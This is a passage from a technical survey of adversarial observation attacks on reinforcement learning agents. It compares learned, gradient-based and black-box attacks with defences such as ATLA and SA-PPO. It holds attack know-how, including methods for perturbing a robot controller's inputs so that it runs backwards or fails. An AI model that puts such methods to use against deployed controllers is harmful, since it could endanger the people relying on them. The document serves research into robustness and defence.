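| Cartpole | DRQN | 4.7 | 13.8 | one policy only |
| MountainCar, continuous | DDPG | 1.0 | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| LunarLander | DDPG | −0.4 | 17.9 | 11.8 |

The learned attacker did more harm than the gradient attack in every row. The gradient attack did almost no harm to the two DDPG agents, and the one in LunarLander scored slightly higher under it. Some LunarLander readings were not scaled like the others, so a budget of 0.05 may be very small there.

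Russo and Proutiere conclude that their attacks carry over well to other policies for the same task. The results on Cartpole and the continuous MountainCar support this, but those on the ordinary MountainCar don't. If the average of 28.5% gives the three policies equal weight, the policy the attacker was trained against lost 49.9%, while the other two lost an average of about 18%. Against those two, the learned attacker was hardly better than the gradient attack, which caused an average loss of 14.5%.

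Another experiment on the ordinary MountainCar nearly isolates the benefit of access to the policy. Both versions of the attacker used the same DDPG learner, but one chose its trial perturbations by adding random noise, while the other sometimes used the policy's gradient to try perturbations that made the agent's least likely action more likely. The car loses one point per step, and the lowest possible score is −200.

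| Attack | Average return | Normalised loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | −103.4 | 0% |
| Gradient attack | −134.6 | 32% |
| Learned attacker, random trials | −163.2 | 62% |
| Learned attacker, gradient-guided trials | −173.6 | 73% |

Access to the policy made a difference of 10.4 points between the two learners, or 11% of the range between the clean return and the floor. Switching from the gradient attack to the learner without access made a difference of 28.6 points, so in this test the attacker's objective mattered more than its access. Each average covers 500 episodes but only five random seeds, and Russo and Proutiere warn that the benefit of gradient-guided trials depends heavily on the parameter settings.

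These attackers were cheap to train. They took 40,000 to 60,000 steps, against 20,000 to 40,000 for training the agents themselves.

Pong needed a different approach because its images contain thousands of pixels. Russo and Proutiere reduced each image to four numbers, the two coordinates of the ball and the heights of the two paddles, and let the attacker change one of them by one pixel. This left eight possible moves, few enough for a DQN to learn. Over 500 episodes of the attacker's training, the agent's score fell from the maximum to near the minimum. The changes also survive rounding to 8-bit grey levels, unlike the smallest perturbations used by Huang, Papernot and colleagues.

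### Four simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO agents that control Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah, all of which earn reward mainly by moving forward. They tested their learned attacker, random noise, an attack that Inkawhich and colleagues built from recordings, and three attacks that use the target's gradients. Two of the gradient attacks, the largest-change and low-valued-action attacks, come from the 2020 paper and appeared in the previous section. The table omits the third, based on work by Pattanaik and colleagues, because it did less harm than the low-valued-action attack on every robot. The budgets are L-infinity limits, and each return is an average over 50 episodes.

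| Robot | Budget | No attack | Noise | Recordings | Gradients: largest change of action | Gradients: low-valued action | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 2,234 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,786 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 3,668 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,637 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

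The learned attacker left the lowest return on all four robots. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the best gradient attack made the robot stop, which leaves a small positive return. The learned attacker made it run backwards, which makes the return negative, so the relative losses are 115% and 109%. Making a robot run backwards takes a long series of matching wrong actions, and an attack that treats each step separately is not optimized to produce one.

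The table also compares attacks with and without access to the agent's network, which the 2019 experiments with recordings did not. For the attack from recordings, Zhang and colleagues trained an imitation of each agent on 100 episodes, computed the perturbation that most changed the imitation's action, and passed it to the agent. One of the gradient attacks does the same with the agent's real network, so the two differ mainly in access. The access gap was 824 points on Hopper and 1,909 on Ant, or 26% and 34% of the clean return, so keeping the network secret gave those two agents some protection. Secrecy gave no measurable protection on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, where the gap was −83 and −199, both within the range that chance could explain with 50 episodes and returns this variable.

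Some columns reflect a more thorough search for a good attack than others. The learned attacker's figure is the lowest from 100 to 200 attackers trained with different settings, while the low-valued-action attack's figure is the lowest from 30 value estimates. More attempts improve the chance of finding a strong attack, but they also make it more likely that the lowest average is partly luck, unless the researchers measure the winner again on new episodes. This matters little for Ant, where the two attacks differ by 1,140 points, but it could account for part of the 250-point difference on Walker2d.

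### Why the best attack with full access is never weaker

In both studies, attackers without access to the network did more harm than attackers that used its gradients. But the best possible black-box attack cannot do more harm than the best possible white-box attack. Suppose two attackers have the same budget, norm, and access to the environment and rewards, but only the white-box attacker has the target's weights. Let $\mathcal B$ be the set of all perturbation rules that the black-box attacker could arrive at by any method, $\mathcal W$ the corresponding set for the white-box attacker, and $J(\chi)$ the target's expected return under the rule $\chi$.

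The white-box attacker can copy any method of the black-box attacker step by step. Where the black-box attacker would query the target, the white-box attacker runs the weights on the same observation and gets the same answer. Where the black-box attacker would train a surrogate or practise in the environment, the white-box attacker does so too. It can therefore arrive at every rule in $\mathcal B$. Since $\mathcal B\subseteq\mathcal W$, and the minimum over a larger set can't be higher,

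$$\min_{\chi\in\mathcal W}J(\chi)\;\le\;\min_{\chi\in\mathcal B}J(\chi).$$

The right side minus the left is the access gap between the best attacks, which is never negative.

Now suppose an experiment finds a reversal, in which the black-box attack it tested leaves a return of $J_B$ and the white-box attack leaves a higher return, $J_W$. Then

$$\min_{\chi\in\mathcal W}J(\chi)\;\le\;\min_{\chi\in\mathcal B}J(\chi)\;\le\;J_B\;<\;J_W,$$

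so the white-box attack was not the best one available. On Ant, the strongest gradient attack fell at least 1,140 points short of what an attacker with the weights could have done. In the ten-step example, the gradient attack leaves 5 and the learned attacker 0.9. The gap is −4.1, though an attacker with the weights could have produced exit just as easily.

The argument concerns expected returns, so a reversal smaller than the sampling error does not refute it. It fails if only the black-box attacker may practise in the environment, because the white-box attacker then can't copy everything the black-box attacker does. Russo and Proutiere avoid this problem by defining a white-box attacker that knows the transition rule, the rewards and the policy, and so could in principle solve the Bellman equation without practice.

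The target appears in the Bellman equation only through its action probabilities, $\pi(a\mid s+\delta)$, so two networks with different weights but the same behaviour have the same worst case. An attacker that can practise on the real target for as long as it likes can therefore learn everything about the target that matters. Having the weights would reduce the practice it needs, but wouldn't let it eventually push the target's return any lower. An attacker limited to recordings or a surrogate can't test its perturbations on the target, so keeping the weights secret may permanently reduce the harm it can do.

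### Training agents against a learned attacker

A learned attacker can also be used to train the agent. In ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), Zhang and colleagues alternate between updating the attacker and updating the agent, holding the other fixed each time. The agent sees only perturbed observations, and one of them is not enough to reveal the true state. Memory helps because it lets the agent compare what it sees now with what it saw and did before. In the grid world with the traps, a policy with an eight-state memory almost cancelled the effect of the attack.

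For each setting, they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. The table compares ordinary PPO agents with ATLA agents with memory. The attacked return is the agent's lowest return under any of the six attacks.

| Robot | Readings | Ordinary agent: clean / attacked | ATLA agent: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 / 636 | 3,487 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 3,920 / 3,219 |
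| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 / −872 | 5,612 / 716 |

The ATLA agent for Walker2d lost only 18% of its return under attack, but the Ant agent still lost 87%. The attacker that the Ant agent trained against has to choose 111 numbers at every step, and may have been too weak to prepare the agent for the strongest attacks. When Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for actions that change abruptly with the observation, the Ant agent's return under attack rose to 3,765.

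Memory was no protection without this training. An ordinary PPO agent with memory on HalfCheetah fell from 5,609 to −886.

Of the 28 agents attacked across all training methods, 23 were harmed most by the learned attacker. For the other five, the gradient attack that aims for low-valued actions left a return 244 to 539 points lower than the learned attacker did. Four of those five were ATLA agents. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) suggests that an agent trained this way may adapt to the particular type of attacker it practises with, which could explain the result. If an ATLA agent loses little reward to a learned attacker of the same type, that is therefore weak evidence that it resists other attackers. The five cases also confirm that 100 to 200 learned attackers can all fail to find the worst case.

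### The cost of practice

Every step of an attacker's training is a query to the target. Zhang and colleagues trained their ordinary agents for 2 million steps, or 10 million for Ant, but do not state how long they trained each attacker. If an attacker also needs 2 million steps, training 100 to 200 attackers against a single target takes 200 to 400 million. At ten steps per second, that is about eight to fifteen months of continuous running on a real robot. A simulator is far faster, but the attacker then needs a copy of the agent to run in it.

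For agents with few inputs, estimating gradients by finite differences at first takes fewer queries than training an attacker. Hopper needs 22 queries per gradient, so 2 million queries would cover about 91 episodes of 1,000 steps. For images, training an attacker soon takes fewer queries. Russo and Proutiere trained their Pong attacker for 2 million steps. By Xiao and colleagues' count, that many queries would give gradients for only about 140 frames.

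The number of inputs is a harder limit. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an attacker can learn a best attack from a number of samples that grows only polynomially. This guarantee is useful on a small grid, but a game with image observations has far too many states for it to be practical. According to *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, training an attacker directly can become intractable when the state space is large. At each step, the attacker chooses thousands of pixel changes at once and gets only a single reward to judge them by.

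Reducing the image to a few features, as in Pong, avoids this but requires knowledge of the game. The attacker must also turn the altered features back into an image, which Russo and Proutiere (2021) call "not trivial" in their conference presentation *Optimal attacks on Reinforcement Learning policies*. Moving a pedestrian in a camera image, for example, is much harder than moving a white paddle one pixel on a black screen.

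*SEBA*, the 2025 method of Huang, Jin and colleagues, keeps the whole image and tries to use less practice. Its attacker trains a "shadow critic" on the target's rewards to estimate the future return under attack, using the target

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s'_{t+1})}\big[Q_{\mathrm{shadow}}(s'_{t+1},a)\big],$$

where $s'_{t+1}$ is the next perturbed observation. The target policy only has to supply actions. The attacker can compute the critic's gradient because the critic is its own network. To save queries, it alternates between practice in the real environment and practice in a learned model of it.

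### When the attacker cannot see the reward

Developers compute rewards to train an agent, but the finished product may no longer produce them. A video game displays its score, for example, but a delivery robot doesn't report its reward. An attacker who can see what the agent does may be able to invent a substitute. Russo and Proutiere let the attacker define its reward as any function of the true state and the agent's action, such as how close the system is to a state the attacker wants, or how much energy the agent spends. If the substitute differs from the real reward, the attack minimises the wrong quantity and may reduce the return by less than it could.

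In 2026 work, He and colleagues instead train a black-box attacker on a surrogate policy, so it never needs the target's own rewards while it learns. It still needs an environment that supplies rewards, and the resulting attack has to transfer to the target, which the MountainCar attacker managed only in part.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that requires no practice on the target. The attacker starts from recordings of the task done safely, which need not come from the target policy. It tests candidate perturbations only on its own models and applies to the target only the perturbation it selects at each step. The attack is designed to make the agent unsafe rather than to lower its return, so its success doesn't show that an attacker could find the return-minimising perturbations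 without seeing rewards.

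## Learned attacks that also use the agent's gradients

The learned attackers in the previous section have to find out by trial and error both which wrong actions will ruin the agent and which perturbations will cause them. An attacker who can read the agent's network can calculate the perturbations and needs to learn only which actions to cause. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, ICLR 2022) introduces an attack that works this way, called PA-AD, for "policy adversarial actor director".

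### A director and an actor

The director is a policy that learns which action the agent should take next for the attacker to do the most harm. The actor learns nothing. It uses the target's gradients to find a perturbation that brings the action about. Each step of the director's training runs as follows:

1. The director observes the true state $s$ and picks an action $\hat a$ for the agent.
2. The actor searches the permitted perturbations for one that makes the agent take $\hat a$.
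3. The agent receives the perturbed observation, acts and earns a reward $r$.
4. The director records $-r$ as its own reward and updates its policy.

If the agent always takes its highest-rated action, the actor looks for the observation

$$g(\hat a,s)=\arg\max_{\|\tilde s-s\|\le\epsilon}\Big(\pi(\hat a\mid\tilde s)-\max_{a\ne\hat a}\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\Big).$$

For example, suppose a Pong agent gives "down", "stay" and "up" probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the director picks "up". The actor changes the image to raise the probability of "up" relative to the most probable other action, and succeeds if "up" becomes the most probable action within the perturbation budget.

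Against an agent that samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director outputs a direction with one number for each action. The numbers add up to zero because the probabilities must still add up to 1. For example, the direction (−1, 0, 1) means that the actor should move probability from "down" to "up", and the actor moves as much as the budget allows.

The director chooses from a far smaller space than an attacker that outputs the perturbation itself. A Pong input has 28,224 values, while an Atari game has at most 18 actions. The simulated robot Ant has 111 readings but only eight motors. The director still has to take the whole state as input.

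The smaller search leaves out no useful attacks, because a perturbation affects the return only through the agent's action probabilities, and two perturbations that lead to the same probabilities do the same harm. Sun and colleagues also proved that there is always a best attack that shifts these probabilities as far as the budget allows, so the attacker can ignore smaller shifts. If moving some probability from "down" to "up" in one state lowers the return, moving more lowers it further.

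### When the attack is optimal

Sun and colleagues proved that no attack with the same budget can reduce the return more than PA-AD does if the director solves its decision problem perfectly and the actor always finds the best perturbation. The proof applies to a fixed target policy and a finite set of states and actions.

In practice, the director is trained with deep reinforcement learning, which often fails to find the best policy in a large problem, and the actor takes only a single FGSM step against ordinary agents. Against agents that draw their actions at random, the actor also doesn't follow the director's direction strictly, because it maximises a weighted sum of the size of the shift and how well the shift matches that direction. Changing the weight on the match from 0.2 to 5 made little difference in the four environments tested. For robots, the director names a set of motor forces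 and the actor gets the agent's output as close to them as it can.

The guarantee also requires access to the target's gradients. Sun and colleagues suggest that an attacker without them could run PA-AD on a surrogate policy and transfer the perturbations, but they didn't test this.

Ordinary gradient attacks lack such a guarantee, as the ten-step example showed. Sometimes the best attack has to leave the agent's preferred action unchanged. Suppose an agent can take 5 points at once or move to a second room, where the right action earns 10 points and the wrong one earns nothing. The agent prefers the second room. An attack that makes this preferred action less likely leads the agent to take the 5 points. The best attack lets the agent enter the second room, or even encourages it to, and then makes it choose the wrong action, so it earns nothing.

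### An earlier network trained through the target

*Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) had already combined a long-term goal with the target's gradients. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz placed a perturbation network in front of a Pong DQN, froze the DQN's weights and trained the combined network as if it were a single DQN. The training signal passed back through the frozen weights to the perturbation network. The attacker needs the DQN's weights only during training, because the finished perturbation network produces each perturbation from the image alone.

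Tretschk and colleagues gave their attacker a point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's end. With an L2 budget of 2.8, about four grey levels per pixel if spread evenly, the eight manipulated agents hit this target about as often as agents trained for it from the start. The experiment shows that small perturbations can give a fixed agent a new goal. They also measured the agents' original return under attack, but they hadn't trained the attacker to lower it.

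The comparison attack in this study closely resembles PA-AD. It used a separate DQN, trained to hit the middle, to choose an action, and FGSM to try to make the target take it. Against five of the targets, FGSM succeeded 86% to 95% of the time, and the attack did about as well as the perturbation network. Against the other three, FGSM succeeded only 49% to 61% of the time, and the attack did much worse. The DQN was trained with full control of the paddle, so it couldn't account for commands that would fail. PA-AD's director is trained with the actor in place, so it can learn to avoid such commands.

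### What gradients add on Atari

Sun and colleagues compared PA-AD with the 2021 attacker of Zhang and colleagues, which learns to reduce the return without using the agent's gradients. Both attackers were trained with the same learning algorithm, for 5 million frames against DQN agents and 10 million against A2C agents. The table shows the DQN results, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The budgets are L-infinity limits on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fifth column gives the lowest return under four attacks that treat each step separately.

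| Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Best step-by-step gradient attack | Learned, no gradients | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
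| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 26 | 202 | 0 |

PA-AD left the lowest return in all seven games and against all six A2C agents, although its lead in Seaquest is small enough to be due to chance. The attacker without gradients did little more harm than noise. In Pong, the difference in return between attacks with and without gradients was 41 points out of a possible 42.

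This gap shows how much faster an attacker learns with gradients, but an attacker without them might still be able to do the same harm. On Cartpole, where the agent has only four readings, both attackers were equally strong in the end. On MountainCar, PA-AD lowered the return to −199.45, almost the minimum of −200, while the attacker without gradients had lowered it only to −128 after the same number of steps. Better-designed black-box attacks could also narrow the gap on images, since the one tested here had to choose a value for every pixel.

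The actor can easily manipulate an undefended DQN. With a budget of 0.005, a gradient attack of 100 steps could make a Pong DQN take any randomly chosen action. The same attack made an image classifier choose a given wrong label only 15% of the time. Sun and colleagues explain that training pushes a classifier's score for the correct label well above the others, whereas a DQN learns to estimate Q-values accurately, and these may be close together. If the actor can force any action, the director fully controls the agent and can reduce its return to what a player trying to lose would score.

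The perturbation budget in Pong is about a twentieth of one grey level, so rounding the image to 8 bits would remove both this attack and the smallest perturbations used by Huang and colleagues.

### What gradients add on simulated robots

The robot tests used the same PPO agents and budgets as the 2021 study. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

| Robot | Learned, no gradients | PA-AD | Access gap | Gap as a share of clean return |
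|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 160 | 476 | 15% |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 804 | 282 | 6% |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −356 | −304 | −4% |
| Ant | −872 | −2,580 | 1,708 | 30% |

Gradients helped most on Ant, which has by far the most sensor readings. On HalfCheetah, the attacker without gradients did more harm, and the difference was too large to be explained by variation between episodes. PA-AD therefore missed a stronger attack there, even though its formulation is optimal. The PA-AD figures are for the best of 50 trained attackers, while the figures without gradients are for the best of 100 to 200, so the method without gradients had more chances to find a strong attacker.

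PA-AD also works with more combinations of settings. Sun and colleagues trained both attackers on Walker2d with 216 combinations. About a fifth brought the return below 2,000 with PA-AD, but only one did without gradients. Most of the attackers trained without gradients left the return between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the clean return of 4,472, so someone who trained only one would most likely have wrongly concluded that this agent was robust.

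PA-AD's head start comes from its actor, which pushes the agent's actions as far as the budget allows even when the director is untrained and its commands are random. PA-AD therefore begins as a passable gradient attack, while the other attacker starts by adding random noise.

### Training agents to keep their actions steady

The bound in the first section limits the lost return to a constant times the largest shift a perturbation can cause in the agent's action probabilities. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used this bound to design a defence that adds a penalty for this shift to the usual training objective, so that the agent learns to act almost the same way on every observation within the budget.

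The bound uses the total variation distance, which is hard to compute for most distributions. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, using the inequality $D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. A PPO robot draws its motor forces from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ that doesn't depend on the state. The divergence then depends only on how far the mean moves, and the penalty becomes

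$$\mathcal R=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\|\hat s-s\|\le\epsilon}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

Suppose a robot has one motor, and its policy samples the motor's force from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the worst perturbation moves the mean force by 0.1, the KL divergence is $\frac12(0.1/0.5)^2=0.02$, and the total variation distance is at most 0.1. The bound on lost return is too loose to be predictive for a shift of that size, so only experiments can show how much return the agent keeps.

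A DQN always takes its highest-rated action, so its penalty applies whenever some perturbation makes another action's rating exceed the preferred action's or come within a small margin of it.

To compute either penalty, the training program must find the worst perturbation for each state. For PPO, ordinary gradient ascent can't start from the original observation, because the shift and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either added random noise to the search or used convex relaxation, which calculates an upper limit on the shift through the whole network.

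The defended agents did much better against the attacks of the time. With a budget of 1/255, PGD lowered an ordinary DQN's return from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. Agents trained with convex relaxation kept returns of 21 in Pong and about 1,232 in BankHeist. On Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 readings, the strongest of five attacks reduced an ordinary PPO agent's return from 5,271 to 884. The return of the defended agent, SA-PPO, fell only from 6,624 to 6,074.

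Convex relaxation can also prove that an action will not change under any perturbation within the budget. In Pong and Freeway, it certified every action the defended agents took, so no attacker with that budget can lower their return, even with full access to the model. It certified 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. An incomplete certificate doesn't guarantee the return, because one changed action can take the agent into situations nobody has checked.

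### The choice of test attack

Zhang and colleagues tested their agents with several gradient attacks. The critic attack uses a critic network that estimates Q-values. It starts from the true state $s^0$ and repeats the step

$$s^{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(s^k-\eta\,\nabla_{s^k}Q\big(s^0,\pi(s^k)\big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The attack thus looks for an observation that makes the agent choose an action with a low value in the true state. The earlier version by Pattanaik and colleagues rated the action in the perturbed state instead, which is the wrong place, because the environment hasn't moved.

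PPO has no critic of this kind, because it learns only the value $V(s)$ of a state. An attack that lowers $V$ finds observations to which the agent assigns a low value, whether or not they make it act badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore added the two attacks that appeared in the earlier robot results. Robust Sarsa, the low-valued-action attack, trains a new Q-value network and runs the critic attack on it. A penalty during training keeps the network's estimates stable when the action changes slightly. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs no critic and makes the largest change in the agent's action, as measured by the KL divergence.

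Whether an agent looked robust depended on which of these attacks it faced. On Walker2d, an ordinary PPO agent scored 4,620 without an attack, 4,589 under the critic attack, and 914 under Robust Sarsa. On Humanoid, the PPO agent scored slightly more under the critic attack than without it, but only 1,036 under Robust Sarsa.

### Defended agents that failed against PA-AD

Sun and colleagues attacked three kinds of defended PPO agent: SA-PPO, the strongest ATLA agent of 2021, and their own PA-ATLA. The ATLA agent trained against a learned attacker that didn't use gradients, and it also had memory and the penalty for abrupt changes. PA-ATLA trained against PA-AD. The fourth column gives the lower of the returns under MAD and Robust Sarsa.

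| Robot | Defence | No attack | MAD or Robust Sarsa | Learned, no gradients | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
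| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The ATLA agent for Walker2d lost 68% of its return to PA-AD, though it seemed very robust against the other attacks, losing 16% to the stronger of the two gradient attacks and 5% to the learned attacker without gradients. On Ant, the SA-PPO agent lost 21% to Robust Sarsa and 130% to PA-AD, which made the agent run backwards.

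Some of this apparent robustness came from weak runs of the older attacks. The SA-PPO agent for Walker2d seems to be the same one that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2020, since the clean returns match. Robust Sarsa left the agent with 2,168 points in that test, while the same kind of attack left it with 3,808 here.

On most robots, gradients helped the attacker more when the agent had a defence. On Walker2d, the access gap was 282 points for the ordinary agent, 1,866 for SA-PPO and 2,439 for ATLA. An attacker without gradients probably learns little when an agent's actions hardly respond to small changes, because most trial perturbations have little effect. ATLA agents had also trained against attackers without gradients.

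PA-ATLA agents may have adapted to their own training attacker in the same way. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent scored 2,521 points under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the attacker without gradients. Sun and colleagues rank the agents by their average return across all the attacks, including noise. SA-PPO on Ant averages 2,855, even though one attack drives it to −1,296. The lowest return is the better guide because a determined attacker would use the strongest attack available.

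Even the lowest return in such a table may not be the worst case, and only a certificate can rule out a stronger attack.

Sun and colleagues attacked several defended Atari agents. In BankHeist, where 98% of the agent's actions were certified, no attack noticeably reduced its return. In RoadRunner, where under half were certified, PA-AD lowered the return from 46,440 to 38,652. They also attacked RADIAL-DQN, an agent trained with a different defence. Its return in RoadRunner was 39,102 without an attack. At a budget of 3/255, it was between 9,808 and 39,866 under four gradient attacks and 1,366 under PA-AD. All of these agents saw a single frame instead of four, and the BankHeist and RoadRunner agents with certificates chose from only six actions, which makes them easier to defend than standard Atari agents.

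On BankHeist with the standard setup, training against PA-AD helped only a little more than the 2020 penalty. At a budget of 1/255, PA-AD reduced the return of an A2C agent trained with the penalty by 19% and that of a PA-ATLA agent by 20%. At 3/255, the reductions were 37% and 30%.

### Defences since 2025

Recent papers acknowledge that the early defences were weaker than they first appeared. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) concludes that methods that keep an agent's actions steady were not robust enough against stronger attacks. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists PA-AD among the attacks that can defeat defences built on the 2020 model.

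*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) divides defences into those that add a penalty to the training objective and those that train the agent on attacked episodes. It lists ATLA and PA-ATLA as examples of the second kind.

Training on attacked episodes requires choosing how strong the attack should be. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that wrong actions compound over an episode, so an attack that is too strong can make the task impossible and leave the agent with nothing to learn from. One that is too weak produces little robustness. In an extreme case of failed training from the 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a PPO agent for Hopper under a critic attack on half of its steps, and it earned only 174 points even without an attack, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary agent.

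## Black-box attacks on control from camera images

In the Atari tests of Sun and colleagues, an attacker that learned from reward alone did little more harm than noise, because it had to choose a value for every pixel by trial and error. SEBA (Huang, Jin and colleagues, CVPR 2026) makes that search easier by using the gradient of the attacker's own critic. It did more harm than any white-box attack in the comparison on simulated robots controlled from images, but less than the white-box attack PA-AD on Atari games.

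### How SEBA works

Each robot policy takes in a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels and outputs motor forces. The attacker can submit images to the policy and see the resulting forces. It can also use the environment and see the rewards. It trains four networks: a critic, a generator, a discriminator and a world model.

The critic takes a perturbed image and the action the target chose in response, and predicts the return the target will collect from then on. Suppose the target earns a reward of 0.9 and the critic predicts a return of 50 from the next perturbed image. With a discount factor of 0.99, training moves the critic's earlier prediction towards 0.9 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.4.

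The generator takes in the clean image and outputs a change to each of its 21,168 values, cut to an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal L_G=\frac1B\sum_{k=1}^{B}\Big[-\log D(s'_k)+\lambda\,Q_{\mathrm{shadow}}(s'_k,a_k)\Big],$$

where $s'_k$ is one of $B$ perturbed images, $a_k$ is the target's action and $Q_{\mathrm{shadow}}$ is the critic's prediction. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image is clean. The discriminator learns to tell clean images from perturbed ones, so the first term keeps the images plausible while the second lowers the predicted return.

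Huang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which gives the discriminator little influence when the predicted returns are large. For example, an image with $D=0.5$ and a predicted return of 10 has a loss of 10.7, while one with $D=0.01$ and a predicted return of 5 has a loss of 9.6. Training therefore favors the second image, even though the discriminator's output indicates that it is almost certainly altered.

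The attacker can't calculate how the target's action depends on the image, so it treats the action as a constant when it updates the generator, and the gradient passes only through the critic's image input. Since a perturbation can reduce the reward only by changing the action, the method works only if the critic has learned which perturbed images tend to come before low returns. If the generator produces an image that the critic wrongly rates as harmful, the target will still earn reward, and the critic will be corrected when it next trains on those rewards. Training alternates between the critic and the generator for 20 rounds, with 5,000 steps for each, because training both at once is often unstable.

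The world model compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code and the reward from the earlier codes and actions. The attacker uses the model to add four imagined steps to every real one, which cuts the environment steps from 800,000 to 160,000. This does not reduce the number of queries, because the target still has to supply an action for each imagined image.

### SimBA and Square

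Huang and colleagues compared SEBA with two query attacks designed for image classifiers. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced SimBA, which builds a perturbation $\delta$ in small steps of size $\eta$. At each step, the attacker picks a random direction $q$ from a set of perpendicular unit vectors. It tries $\delta+\eta q$, then $\delta-\eta q$ if necessary, and keeps a change that lowers the probability of the correct label. Because the directions are perpendicular, the perturbation after $T$ steps satisfies $\|\delta\|_2^2\le T\eta^2$.

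SimBA tests each direction with one or two queries. In the simplest version, a direction is a single input value, so SimBA's 400 queries per frame here could change at most 400 of the 21,168 values. The attacker can also use smooth wave patterns that cover the whole image, because low-frequency noise is more likely to fool a network.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes one square block of pixels at a time. The attacker picks a random position, changes the block by about as much as the budget allows, and keeps the change if the score improves. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

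Both attacks need a score to measure whether a change to the image helped. A classifier can output the probability of the correct label, but these robot policies output only motor forces. An attacker could use the distance between the new forces and the usual ones, but a large change in the forces doesn't always reduce the return much.

### The reversal on five robot tasks

Huang and colleagues attacked policies for five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained the policies with DrQ-SAC, an algorithm for learning control from images, and averaged all results over ten random seeds. Every attack had the same budget of 8/255, or eight grey levels, which is large enough for the perturbation to remain after rounding to an 8-bit image.

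The table gives the returns, which normally fall between 0 and 1,000 on these tasks, so relative and normalised loss agree. OPTIMAL is the learned attacker of Russo and Proutiere and of Zhang and colleagues, adapted to images. The table omits the Carlini–Wagner attack, which reduced returns less than PGD on every task.

| Attack | Access | Cheetah Run | Walker Walk | Walker Run | Reacher Hard | Hopper Stand |
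|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 859 | 944 | 718 | 871 | 850 |
| PGD | White-box | 151 | 343 | 118 | 232 | 1.9 |
| Critic attack | White-box | 118 | 231 | 117 | 214 | 8.5 |
| MAD | White-box | 29 | 150 | 39 | 26 | 1.3 |
| PA-AD | White-box | 147 | 324 | 186 | 45 | 25 |
| SimBA | Queries | 52 | 69 | 33 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Square | Queries | 183 | 752 | 258 | 871 | 652 |
| OPTIMAL | Queries, environment, rewards | 272 | 631 | 326 | 593 | 332 |
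| SEBA | Queries, environment, rewards | 1.6 | 36 | 17 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

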